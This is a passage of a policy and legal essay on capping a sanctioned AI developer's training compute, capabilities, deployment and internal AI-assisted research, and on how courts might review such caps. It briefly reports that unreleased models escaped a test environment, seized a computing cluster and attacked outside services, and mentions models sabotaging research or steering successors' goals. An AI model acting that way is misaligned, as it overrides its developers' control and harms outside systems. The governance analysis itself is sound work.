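Public benchmarks let the licensee, its rivals and a court check the result, but they are also the easiest to train a model to score higher or lower on. AI Futures Project would measure capability with something like the ECI, adding private benchmarks to make the measure harder to game.

If a private test runs on the licensee's own servers, the logs will record every question, and the licensee could read them. The examiners would have to run the test on isolated machines under their own control or use each set of questions only once. Single use is expensive for tasks that take people 32 hours.

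The government may not yet be able to run such tests. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews OpenAI's proposal for federal model testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center. Khan points out that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and that CAISI would develop these methods with the companies it tests. The government has classified intelligence and relevant expertise but lacks model access and enough specialist staff. Khan also argues that with only about five frontier developers, government examiners could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private examiners. IFP recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year.

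OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. In a capped license, that rule would reward the licensee for slowing the test. But an open-ended wait would be unfair to the licensee, so after, say, 30 days, the license could let it hire an outside examiner from an approved list.

If a regulator alleges a breach but withholds most of its evidence, there would be little evidence for the licensee to answer or a judge to review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how little outsiders may see. METR had extensive access and published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A regulator could publish sample questions and the scoring method, then let an independent expert examine the full test under a duty of secrecy.

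A general index may also miss the danger the regulator cares about most. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch had to add 34 to create a separate Cyber ECI. A model with a general score of 158 and a cyber score of 168 would comply with a general ceiling of 165, even though it might be very good at breaking into computers.

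The separate scores suit a fixed ceiling but not a growth limit, because Epoch AI scales them so that every subject appears to improve at the same overall pace as the general index. This hides any long-run difference between subjects. A test for one danger also can't detect a danger nobody thought to test for, and a licensee might pass it by leaving a subject out of the training data, then keep scaling. To stop a licensee's models from improving in general, the regulator needs the general ceiling as well, and a breach of either ceiling should stop a run.

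## Capping deployment and internal use

A regulator can also restrict who uses a strong model and for what, while letting the licensee keep it. These limits can take effect immediately, without waiting for a training run or a test result. Deployment limits apply to people outside the company, while limits on internal use apply to the licensee's own staff, especially when they use AI models to build better ones.

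### Limits on outside use

These sample conditions are again inventions for the imaginary licensee.

| Limit | Sample condition | What an inspector counts | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved customers | Only 50 listed organizations may use the model | Contracts | A listed customer resells access |
| Number of users | No more than 100,000 users | Accounts | Many people or AI agents share one account |
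| Volume of output | No more than 100 billion tokens a day | Tokens written | Some tokens go uncounted |
| Tools and autonomy | No web access, and a person approves the model's work every 30 minutes | Tools switched on, and time between approvals | Customers connect their own tools |
| Weights | The licensee gives nobody a copy of the weights | Copies | The licensee releases a smaller model trained on the outputs |

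Resale matters most when capping the number of users, because software companies routinely build products on other developers' models, and one listed customer could serve a million people. The license should define a customer as anyone who sends requests to the model, directly or through a reseller, and require resellers to keep lists of their own customers. A license that caps the number of users should also cap each user's volume, since one person can run hundreds of agents at once.

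Token volume is easy to measure because developers already meter tokens for billing. The license condition has to specify whether hidden reasoning counts toward the cap. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before each 1,000-token answer, a cap that counts only visible text lets it generate ten times the stated number of tokens.

A volume cap can also backfire. With a model of 10^12 active parameters, the licensee's 100,000 chips could generate about 1.7 trillion tokens a day. A cap of 100 billion tokens a day would use only 6% of the chips, and the licensee could move the rest to research.

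Autonomy is the hardest of these to limit. The licensee can switch off its own tools, but a customer can write software that reads the model's text and carries out the commands in it. Human approval can also become a formality, since someone who approves 400 actions an hour has nine seconds for each. The regulator could test reviewers by planting bad actions and counting how many of those they reject.

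A ban on releasing weights needs careful wording because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. It should cover any model trained on the restricted model's outputs, but it needs an exception for cloud companies that store the encrypted weights for the licensee.

### Models that never leave the company

A licensee could obey all these limits and still use the model as much as it liked inside the company. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Limits on customers or volume wouldn't have applied, because the models had no customers. IFP says neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

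Internal use can also speed up development. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If AI help doubled the pace at which the licensee's methods improved, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would become ninefold, and a fixed compute cap would loosen much faster.

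Several federal bills address internal models, mostly by requiring reports. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, as IFP describes it, developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research. These reporting requirements don't limit internal use, though a regulator could use the reports to decide when to impose a limit.

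### A minimum share for customers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed several ways to slow all American frontier developers. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave any surplus idle. The group considers this a stopgap. Companies could stockpile training data before the pause began, and their engineers would continue making models cheaper to run.

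A longer-lasting version sets two minimums, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave only 5% for capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable. The imaginary licensee would have 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for this work, and a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP on them would take almost eight years.

The customer share lets companies keep earning revenue. The safety share directs freed-up chips to safety research, which often needs a lot of compute. The group requires publication because it doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research, since most projects mix the two and the company knows far more about them. A company that did capabilities research on this compute would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. A licensee sanctioned alone would have even less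 reason to do so, because its rivals wouldn't be publishing anything in return.

Publication could also make the safety research less useful, because researchers might avoid testing their methods on the company's newest code if publishing the results would reveal it. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% and let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions. The minimum would rise to 25% once the arrangement was producing safety results without much capability progress.

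Serving customers can contribute to training. Suppose an outside company buys the output of 20,000 of the licensee's chips, has the model attempt reinforcement learning tasks, and sends back the graded attempts. Those chips would count as serving a customer while they produced training data. To prevent this, the group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data or anything else saved while serving customers. The second ban would also stop the licensee from using real examples of misuse to teach its model to refuse, but a license could allow that with the regulator's approval.

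A percentage is a weak sanction because the licensee can raise its allowance by buying more chips, as it can under the proportional limit in California's SB 27. The license should convert the 5% into a fixed number of chip-hours and set a short accounting period. If the licensee could average its usage over a year, it could use the entire fleet for capabilities research for 18 days.

The AI Futures Project argues that compute shares are hard for a government to abuse, because they apply equally to every frontier company and a breach is fairly clear-cut. A condition imposed on a single violator would not treat companies equally, but a breach would still be fairly clear-cut. Under the group's preferred long-term system, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe. This would reward safer methods as well as slower progress, but compliance with a limit such as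 1% a month would depend on the assessors' judgment, and a licensee would have many grounds to dispute an estimate of 1.2%.

The group modeled the minimums as starting once AI had fully automated software engineering. It also assumed that published safety research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute, which makes the two minimums equivalent to a 90% customer minimum. Most of the delay from a constant share comes at relatively low levels of capability, which the group considers a drawback because it would rather slow the later and more dangerous stages.

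By November the idea had become a direct cap on capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up a more durable policy.

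### Doing AI research with older models

As an alternative to minimum shares, the AI Futures Project suggests limiting AI research to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR measured in November, nine months is two and a half doublings. With the newest model at a horizon of 27 hours, the licensee's researchers would be using a model with a horizon of about 5 hours.

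The group gives several reasons for the delay:

- It postpones the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own goals.
- The public would probably get each model before the company's researchers did, which would give society more time to respond.
- It has the largest effect if AI starts improving itself quickly. People who doubt that this will happen should expect the rule to cost little.

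In the group's modeling, at low capability levels the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the minimum shares do, and at high levels it allows slower progress, which is closer to what the authors want.

The rule depends on when training ends. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that this would be quite difficult to determine, and that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models behaved as intended. Suppose the licensee finishes pretraining on January 1 and reinforcement learning on March 1, then updates the model every month. If the nine months run from the end of pretraining, researchers may use the model from October 1. If they run from the end of reinforcement learning, the date is December 1. If every update restarts the nine months, researchers may not use the model for as long as the monthly updates continue.

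A licensee would choose to start the clock at the end of pretraining and leave as much of the improvement as possible until afterward. One solution is to restart the clock whenever the compute used for updates since the last start exceeds a small share of the model's training compute, not counting safety fixes that the regulator has approved. The share would have to be very small, perhaps about 0.1%, because a useful distillation run might take only 0.2% of the licensee's cap.

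elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, suggest a version that avoids the date. Researchers could use any model no more capable than the best one the company had trained by a set number of months earlier. The licensee and the regulator would then argue about test scores instead, with all the uncertainty that comes with them.

The other disputed phrase is "conducted or assisted", which might cover an engineer who asks a new model to summarize research papers, or to fix a bug in software that both trains models and serves customers. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to judge such cases "with some iteration". It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to exploit.

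The licensee's researchers might also use a rival's newest model. The proposed wording covers any developer's AI, but the licensee may not know when a rival finished training. The license could count nine months from the rival model's release, since the released version must have finished training before its release.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei proposes a much shorter delay of the same kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the overall pace of frontier development. Parekh summarizes the last part as blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

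Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei treats it as a spectrum, from models that write code for filtering data to models that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposed speed limit, which would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially.

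Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. If it took six more generations of models to reach the point of no return, and all progress stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 84 days.

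Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get an even smaller figure for the 14-day wait, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Their estimates and Lifland's both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
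|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland says the uncertainty is high. By the same modeling, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

A fixed wait matters more when new models arrive more often. If the licensee finishes one a year, a 60-day wait keeps its researchers from using the best model for about a sixth of the time. If it finishes one a month, they are always about two models behind. The wait would therefore slow development most when models were improving each other fastest, the situation Amodei wants to prevent.

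The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves a loophole. A licensee could train twelve models in a year, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none was significantly better than its predecessor. Lifland's estimates avoid this by assuming that the wait applies to every improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. A license could compare each new model with the best one researchers were already allowed to use, so that small improvements add up.

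If all frontier developers had to wait 60 days, a regulator could sanction a violator by extending its wait to nine months. The statute should state whether the agency may lengthen the wait for one company or only for everyone.

### Limits that start only when research becomes dangerous

IFP would restrict automated AI research only if a company crossed thresholds set in advance. The government would specify which kinds of this research were likely to pose severe risks and set the thresholds for them. It would encourage a company that crossed one to move chips and staff to serving customers, developing applications, making models safer or helping society withstand the effects.

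IFP chose this approach partly because experts disagree about how far automation will go. Someone who expects little acceleration can accept a limit that starts only if acceleration happens. IFP also wants to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI products or putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. It doesn't think current automation justifies restrictions, and it recommends only that CAISI prepare guidelines. Even under this version of pacing, capabilities might improve much faster than they do today.

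An if-then clause in a license might require the licensee to halve its capabilities research if AI agents completed most of its day-long research tasks without human help. The licensee could delay the restriction by having a person approve each result or by splitting day-long tasks into hour-long ones. If a company has already broken its license, it seems better to impose the limit immediately and use the thresholds to decide when to tighten it. The incentives IFP favors would also have to become requirements, or the licensee could decline them.

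### Sorting research from everything else

To enforce any of these internal limits, evaluators must know which computing jobs are AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job with its chip-hours and the person or account responsible. The log would also record the code and data used in each research job, the model used in each inference job, and whether that inference job's output later went into training. If an AI agent started a research job, the entry would link the job to that agent.

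AI classifiers and human reviewers would then label each job. Work with any positive effect on capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. In one illustrative disclosure, a company devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities, including 2% used to serve customers whose data it later trains on. After a reallocation, the capabilities share falls to 20% and the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

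Suppose the licensee logs a job as a safety evaluation, and the job uses 8,000 chips for four days and produces two million graded answers. If the log shows that a training run used those answers a week later, the evaluator should relabel the job and count its 768,000 chip-hours as capabilities research.

Some jobs will still be hard to classify. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They allow exclusions because companies could use the rest of their compute for safety and because outside access spreads information about what models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Following this approach, a license could count every job as capabilities research unless the licensee showed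 otherwise.

Westover and Sheffield also treat jobs that use little compute as negligible. That works for a cap on compute but not for a rule about which models researchers may use. A 1,000-token answer takes one of the licensee's chips about five seconds, and it might contain the idea for a better training method. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a delay on internal use requires verified compute records, because a company could otherwise run the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors.

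Some customers also require developers not to keep their conversations, so Dean and Larsen's log would contain no transcripts for those customers. The licensee could hide its own research by running it through such an account. The license could require transcripts to be kept for affiliates, contractors and anyone who supplies the licensee with data or code.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects every two weeks, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If the licensee had mislabeled 5% of that compute, and evaluators recognized every mislabeled project they examined, they would have a 79% chance of finding at least one in a single sample and a 95% chance across two.

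The authors think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, the error would be 6,000 of the licensee's chips, more than the 5,000 that the 70% and 25% minimums leave for capabilities research. A 15% cap would be easier to enforce because the same error would be less than half the allowance.

elifland and romeo slightly prefer a cap on research compute to a delay on using new models, but would ideally combine them. The cap slows progress immediately, while the delay has more effect over the long term. For a sanctioned licensee the cap seems the better place to start, because evaluators can look for large jobs. They would have to catch much smaller ones to enforce the delay.

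### Access that the company can't withdraw

Evaluators can't classify jobs they aren't allowed to see. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to an independent assessment by METR, and Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. He describes the commitment as voluntary.

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post saw this as a serious weakness. One argued that a company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then narrow access once an audit might constrain its training. Another noted that companies taking part in METR's Frontier Risk Report could redact findings and leave, whereas bank examiners have a legal right of access. Amodei's proposed law, which Parekh describes as modeled on bank supervision, would make employee-like access mandatory. A White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry, but because these are only recommendations,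 they give an evaluator no right to stay when a company objects.

Suppose an evaluator asks about the 8,000-chip job and the licensee responds by ending the evaluator's contract. This is a breach if the license requires access, but only grounds for suspicion if access was voluntary. To impose that requirement, the regulator needs statutory authority to demand access, which the SAFE AI Act draft would provide. The regulator should also choose the evaluators and have sole power to dismiss them. The condition should list what evaluators may see, including job records, code, and the instructions that staff give to AI models. It should also let them arrive unannounced and interview employees without managers present.

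Fines alone might not deter a licensee from refusing inspection if the work it was hiding were valuable enough. The license could therefore treat every chip-hour that evaluators couldn't inspect as capabilities research. A 5% allowance would let the licensee use about 11 million chip-hours a quarter for that research. Locking the evaluators out for five days would add its fleet's 12 million chip-hours to the count and put it over the allowance for the whole quarter.

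## Grounds on which a developer could challenge a cap

The licensee could sue before anyone accused it of exceeding the cap. In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Comcast challenge a limit on cable companies' size that the agency hadn't yet enforced. To show harm, Comcast needed only a senior vice president's statement that it would have seriously pursued a particular deal, which it didn't identify, if not for the limit. An AI licensee could file a similar statement about a planned training run.

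The agency would then have to defend the cap with little evidence of how it worked, so the case would depend on the statute, the wording of the condition and the agency's written reasons. Most of the relevant court decisions concern federal agencies. If a state imposed the cap, claims about fair notice and speech would be much the same, because they rest on the US Constitution. State law would mostly determine whether the agency had authority to impose the cap and gave adequate reasons for it.

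### Authority from Congress

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate, forbids agencies to impose sanctions that no law authorizes, and its definition of a sanction is broad enough to include a cap. If the licensing statute allowed "reasonable conditions", the agency would argue that a cap is one of them.

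The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes that argument risky. A 1977 emergency law lets the President "regulate" importation, and Trump relied on it to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner. Six Justices held that the law didn't authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the law lists nine actions, and imposing tariffs isn't among them. When Congress delegates its tariff power, it does so expressly and with limits, such as a maximum rate of 15% for 150 days.

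Roberts and two other Justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive branch to point to clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of vast economic or political significance. They gave weight to the fact that no President had used the emergency law for tariffs in half a century. A cap on an AI developer would also be new. The sums at stake in the earlier cases Roberts cites range from billions of dollars in compliance costs to $430 billion in student debt, and a cap on a large developer could plausibly cost billions. The agency would reply that regulators routinely sanction individual violators.

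In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the law professor Ronald Levin argues that the major questions doctrine may now matter less. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues rejected the tariffs using ordinary methods of interpretation, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett now describes the doctrine as an application of those methods. Even if it does matter less, that wouldn't help an AI regulator much, because the government's reading of a general word failed under both the doctrine and ordinary interpretation.

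A commenter on an AI Futures Project post argues that no existing statute authorizes compute allocation or capability caps. That conclusion is probably right, although the comment attributes the major questions reasoning to the whole Court when only three Justices joined it. The commenter considers the Defense Production Act the main alternative to the emergency law. The Act's allocation power is meant to increase factory production, but the government would be using it to reduce what data centers produce.

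The banking statute behind the Wells Fargo order offers better wording. It lets regulators require a bank to "restrict the growth of the institution" when they order it to correct a violation. An AI statute could likewise let the regulator limit one licensee's training compute, chips, model capability, deployment and internal use after finding a violation. It should also set a maximum duration for those limits, perhaps two years unless the agency makes new findings. Courts would probably accept a specific, limited power more readily than an open-ended one.

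### Fair notice

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires the government to tell people what it forbids before it punishes them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012) applied this rule to a regulator that had changed its policy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had usually tolerated isolated swearing and brief nudity on television. In 2004 it announced that even a single expletive could be indecent, then applied the stricter policy to programs that had aired in 2002 and 2003. It fined ABC and its affiliates nearly $1.24 million for seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. The Court set the orders aside because the broadcasters couldn't have known about the policy when they aired the programs.

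The FCC didn't fine Fox, and it promised not to hold the broadcasts against the network. The Court still ruled for Fox, partly because the FCC had the legal power to consider past offenses when setting later penalties. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it issued a formal warning about ambiguous conduct and could later cite it to lower the cap.

In the D.C. Circuit's *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the rules were unclear from the start. The company had used a solvent to clean toxic chemicals out of old transformers and purified part of the solvent for reuse. The EPA interpreted its rules as requiring the company to burn all the solvent immediately, and fined it $25,000. The court accepted the EPA's interpretation as permissible but threw out the fine, because a company that read the rules and the agency's public statements in good faith couldn't have identified that requirement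 with "ascertainable certainty".

The term "training run" could fail this test. Suppose the licensee trains a model with 4.8×10^26 FLOP, stops for two weeks, and then adds 0.6×10^26 to the saved weights. The licensee counts two runs, each under its cap of 5×10^26, but the regulator counts one run of 5.4×10^26. If the condition says only that no training run may exceed the cap, both readings are reasonable, and a court would probably refuse to uphold a penalty. Capping a running total that never resets would remove this ambiguity.

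The phrase "substantially more capable" is worse, because two honest engineers could look at the same scores and disagree about whether a model meets it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored eight points higher than Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the phrase gives no way to tell whether eight points is enough. The wording "more than five points higher on the version of the index attached to this license" would remove that ambiguity, though the agency would have to explain why it chose five.

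Measurement error is a weaker basis for a vagueness claim. In *Fox*, the Court explained that a rule is vague when it is unclear which fact the government must prove, not when that fact is merely hard to prove. If the license clearly counts failed restarts toward the cap, a dispute over whether they used 0.2×10^26 or 0.4×10^26 is about evidence. If the license doesn't mention restarts, the licensee can claim it had no notice that they counted.

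### Reasons for the number

Courts also set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice often means that the agency hasn't explained them properly. The FCC twice lost in court, partly on this ground, when it tried to cap the size of cable companies under a 1992 law. The law required the FCC to stop operators from becoming large enough to unfairly block new channels.

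The FCC calculated that a new channel needed 15 million subscribers, or roughly 20% of the market. It assumed that a channel would reach only half the subscribers of the companies that carried it, so the channel would need access to companies with 40% of the market. The FCC then limited each cable company to 30% of the market, so that 40% would still be available if the two largest companies both refused to carry the channel.

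In *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), the D.C. Circuit accepted the FCC's concern that one large cable operator might refuse to carry a channel, but not its concern that two might. The FCC had no evidence that operators would collude, and the law didn't let it restrict them because they might independently make the same choice. Without the unsupported assumption of a second refusal, the FCC's own figures supported a cap of 60% of subscribers, rather than the 30% it had set.

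The FCC had also limited the share of channels that a cable company could fill with programming from its own affiliates to 40%. The U.S. Court of Appeals complained that the agency seemed to have "plucked the 40% limit out of thin air". The court wanted the FCC to explain why 50% was too high and 30% too low, though it didn't expect the agency to show that 40% was better than 39% or 41%.

In 2008 the FCC recalculated the limit with new figures and again arrived at 30%. This time the D.C. Circuit struck it down because the calculation largely ignored satellite television, which had grown to a third of the market. The data on whether new channels survived ended in 2001. The FCC had said that adjusting for satellite competition would be "quite difficult", but the court replied that difficulty may justify simplifying assumptions, not ignoring a clearly relevant variable.

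For a compute cap, the equivalent variable is algorithmic progress. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary enormously, but an agency that left it out for that reason would be repeating the FCC's mistake. It could justify 5×10^26 in a few steps:

1. Outside testers found that the licensee's safeguards worked on its models up to 4.6×10^26 FLOP and failed on one trained with 10^27.
2. The agency assumes that training methods become three times as efficient each year, and it will review the cap in six months.
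3. By then, a run of 5×10^26 will be worth about 8.7×10^26 in today's terms, which is still below the level where the safeguards failed.
4. A cap of 10^27 would start at that level and be worth 1.7×10^27 by the review.

The licensee would probably attack the second step. If efficiency only doubled each year, a cap of 7×10^26 would also stay just below 10^27 until the review. The agency would need to explain why it assumed efficiency would triple rather than double, but it wouldn't have to prove that 5×10^26 was better than 5.1×10^26.

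Sudden jumps in ability could justify a wider margin. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP. It also reports the objection that such jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. An agency that relied on these jumps to justify its margin should answer that objection in its decision.

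Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later. But the Supreme Court held in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) that courts should be especially deferential to an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science. A developer could therefore successfully challenge a cap much more easily if the regulator failed to explain it than if the explanation was debatable.

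### Changing what the words mean

Suppose the statute lets the agency limit "inputs to frontier development", and two years later the agency decides that these inputs include purchased training data. Before *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), a court would have accepted the agency's interpretation if the statute was ambiguous and the interpretation was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to the agency's expertise, especially if its view has been consistent.

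Congress can, however, expressly delegate a decision to the agency. If the statute let the agency limit "training compute, as the agency defines it by rule", the court would check that the definition stayed within the delegated power and that the agency had reasoned properly. Because AI training changes quickly, this wording seems safer than a detailed definition in the statute.

Courts defer a little more to the agency when it interprets its own regulations. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court defers only if the text is still genuinely ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The agency's reading must also be reasonable and official, draw on its expertise, and reflect its considered judgment. Courts won't defer to an argument invented for the lawsuit or to a new reading that would unfairly surprise the company.

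*Kisor* was about regulations, and it isn't clear how far it applies to conditions in one company's license. Courts often interpret water-pollution permits much as they interpret contracts. A court that treated an AI license the same way might interpret an unclear phrase against the agency that wrote it. The agency would do better to put its definitions in a regulation and refer to them in the license.

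Agencies may still change their policies. In an earlier round of the indecency litigation, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency should acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that it is better than the old one. The agency needs to explain the change more fully if companies have relied heavily on the old policy. If the agency had told the licensee that synthetic data didn't count, and the licensee had spent four months on a run planned around that answer, a new definition should apply only to later runs.

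### Why this company and not its rivals?

An unreasonable limit on every developer gives several wealthy companies a reason to fight it, but if the limit applies to only one, the others lose nothing and may gain customers. In *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), Justice Robert Jackson warned that officials can most easily act arbitrarily when they are allowed to apply a rule to only a few people and spare everyone else. A government could use a cap on one AI developer to punish it for criticizing the President or refusing a military contract, and call the cap a safety measure.

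A licensee has several legal arguments, though none is easy to win. Under *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), even a single person can claim unequal treatment if the government deliberately treated them differently from others in the same position without a rational basis. Courts are reluctant to second-guess discretionary decisions on this ground, and the licensee's violation would usually give the agency a rational basis. The stronger argument is that the agency acted arbitrarily by treating similar violations differently without explaining why.

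A developer could also challenge a cap as retaliation for protected speech. Suppose two developers report a serious incident ten days late, and the agency fines one but caps the other, whose chief executive had criticized the administration that month. If the capped developer showed that the criticism was a substantial reason for the cap, the agency would have to prove that it would have imposed the same cap anyway.

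If Congress named the company in a statute, the licensee could also argue that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person without trial. The Constitution forbids such laws, but courts define punishment narrowly. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a speech challenge to a law that singled out one company's app, because the app's size and its links to a foreign adversary justified the different treatment.

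A published schedule that matches violations to sanctions before anyone has broken a rule would best protect both sides. For example, it could cap a developer that hides an incident at the compute used for its last model with approved safeguards until an outside review is complete. If the schedule lets the agency choose between a fine and a cap, it should list the facts that decide the choice. The agency should also publish its reasons in every case, including when it declines to impose a cap. These measures would not stop a hostile government, but they would give a judge a standard for reviewing the decision.

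### Speech claims about code and model outputs

A licensee could also argue that a cap restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. Its best precedent on size limits is probably *Time Warner*, where the court found that a cap on subscribers interfered with cable companies' speech by "restricting the number of viewers to whom they can speak". The FCC's cap therefore had to pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires a limit to serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The FCC also needed evidence that the harm the cap was meant to prevent was real.

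The comparison with cable companies is closest for a limit on the number of people who may use a model. But an AI developer doesn't choose each answer the way a cable company chooses which programs to carry. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A developer could respond that it shapes a model's character and opinions through training, and that users have their own right to receive information. Courts haven't settled either argument.

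The First Amendment claim is weaker for caps on training compute or chips, because they restrict how much arithmetic a company performs, regardless of what the model later outputs. The law also restricts many activities that speakers depend on, such as building printing plants, without treating every restriction as censorship. A court might still assume that some speech was involved and apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case. The cap would then probably survive if the government had evidence of a real danger and set the cap no tighter than that danger required.

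In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York held that computer code can be speech, but it still upheld an order against posting a program that broke the encryption on DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. A regulator could make the same argument for a ban on releasing model weights, which are even harder for a person to read than code.

A developer would have its strongest speech claims against conditions that depend on content. A rule that a model may not discuss a political subject, or an approval process that considers the model's opinions, would face strict scrutiny if the court treated the output as speech, and would probably fail. A requirement to get approval before releasing weights could resemble a prior restraint, in which the government reviews speech before publication. The license should therefore define the danger by what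 a model can do, set a deadline for decisions and allow prompt court review. Conditions that make the licensee publish its safety research raise a separate compelled-speech question, so the agency should be ready to explain why a confidential report wouldn't be enough.

### Exact limits and anti-circumvention clauses

A licensee can design around an exact cap, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit under the export limits. For example, it could train two models with 4×10^26 FLOP each and send each request to whichever model handles it better. Neither model would breach a cap of 5×10^26 FLOP, but customers would get something closer to a single model trained with 8×10^26 FLOP.

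An anti-circumvention clause that bans any arrangement with the purpose or effect of defeating the cap might cover the pair of models, but it might also cover a better training method or a purchase of cleaner data, because both make a capped model stronger. The licensee couldn't tell in advance which improvements were lawful.

A clause based on purpose is easier to defend against a vagueness challenge than one based on effect. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court noted that requiring intent can make a rule less vague, because it protects people who break the rule innocently. The Court also applies a looser vagueness test to business regulation, partly because companies can ask the regulator what a rule means. Banking law combines an exact number with a purpose clause. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting up a deposit to evade the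 report is a crime.

Purpose is harder to prove. If the licensee says that it built two models to serve customers more cheaply, the agency needs emails, planning documents or witnesses to show otherwise. An effect clause avoids that problem but gives the agency power over almost any improvement. One compromise is to attach different consequences to the two tests:

- Exceeding the number is a violation and brings the stated penalty.
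- An arrangement with the purpose of defeating the cap is also a violation, and the license lists examples, such as splitting one project between affiliates.
- If an arrangement has that effect but the agency can't show purpose, the agency may order the licensee to stop. It may penalize only what the licensee does after receiving the order.

Under the third rule, the licensee would have to stop combining its two models but wouldn't be penalized for having tried. The license should also bar the agency from counting the order to stop as a past violation. A promise of leniency might not be enough, since the FCC's promise to Fox was not enough. The licensee would still gain some time from each new workaround. If the agency took a month to respond, the licensee's whole fleet could perform about 10^26 operations in that time.

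### Settling questions before they become violations

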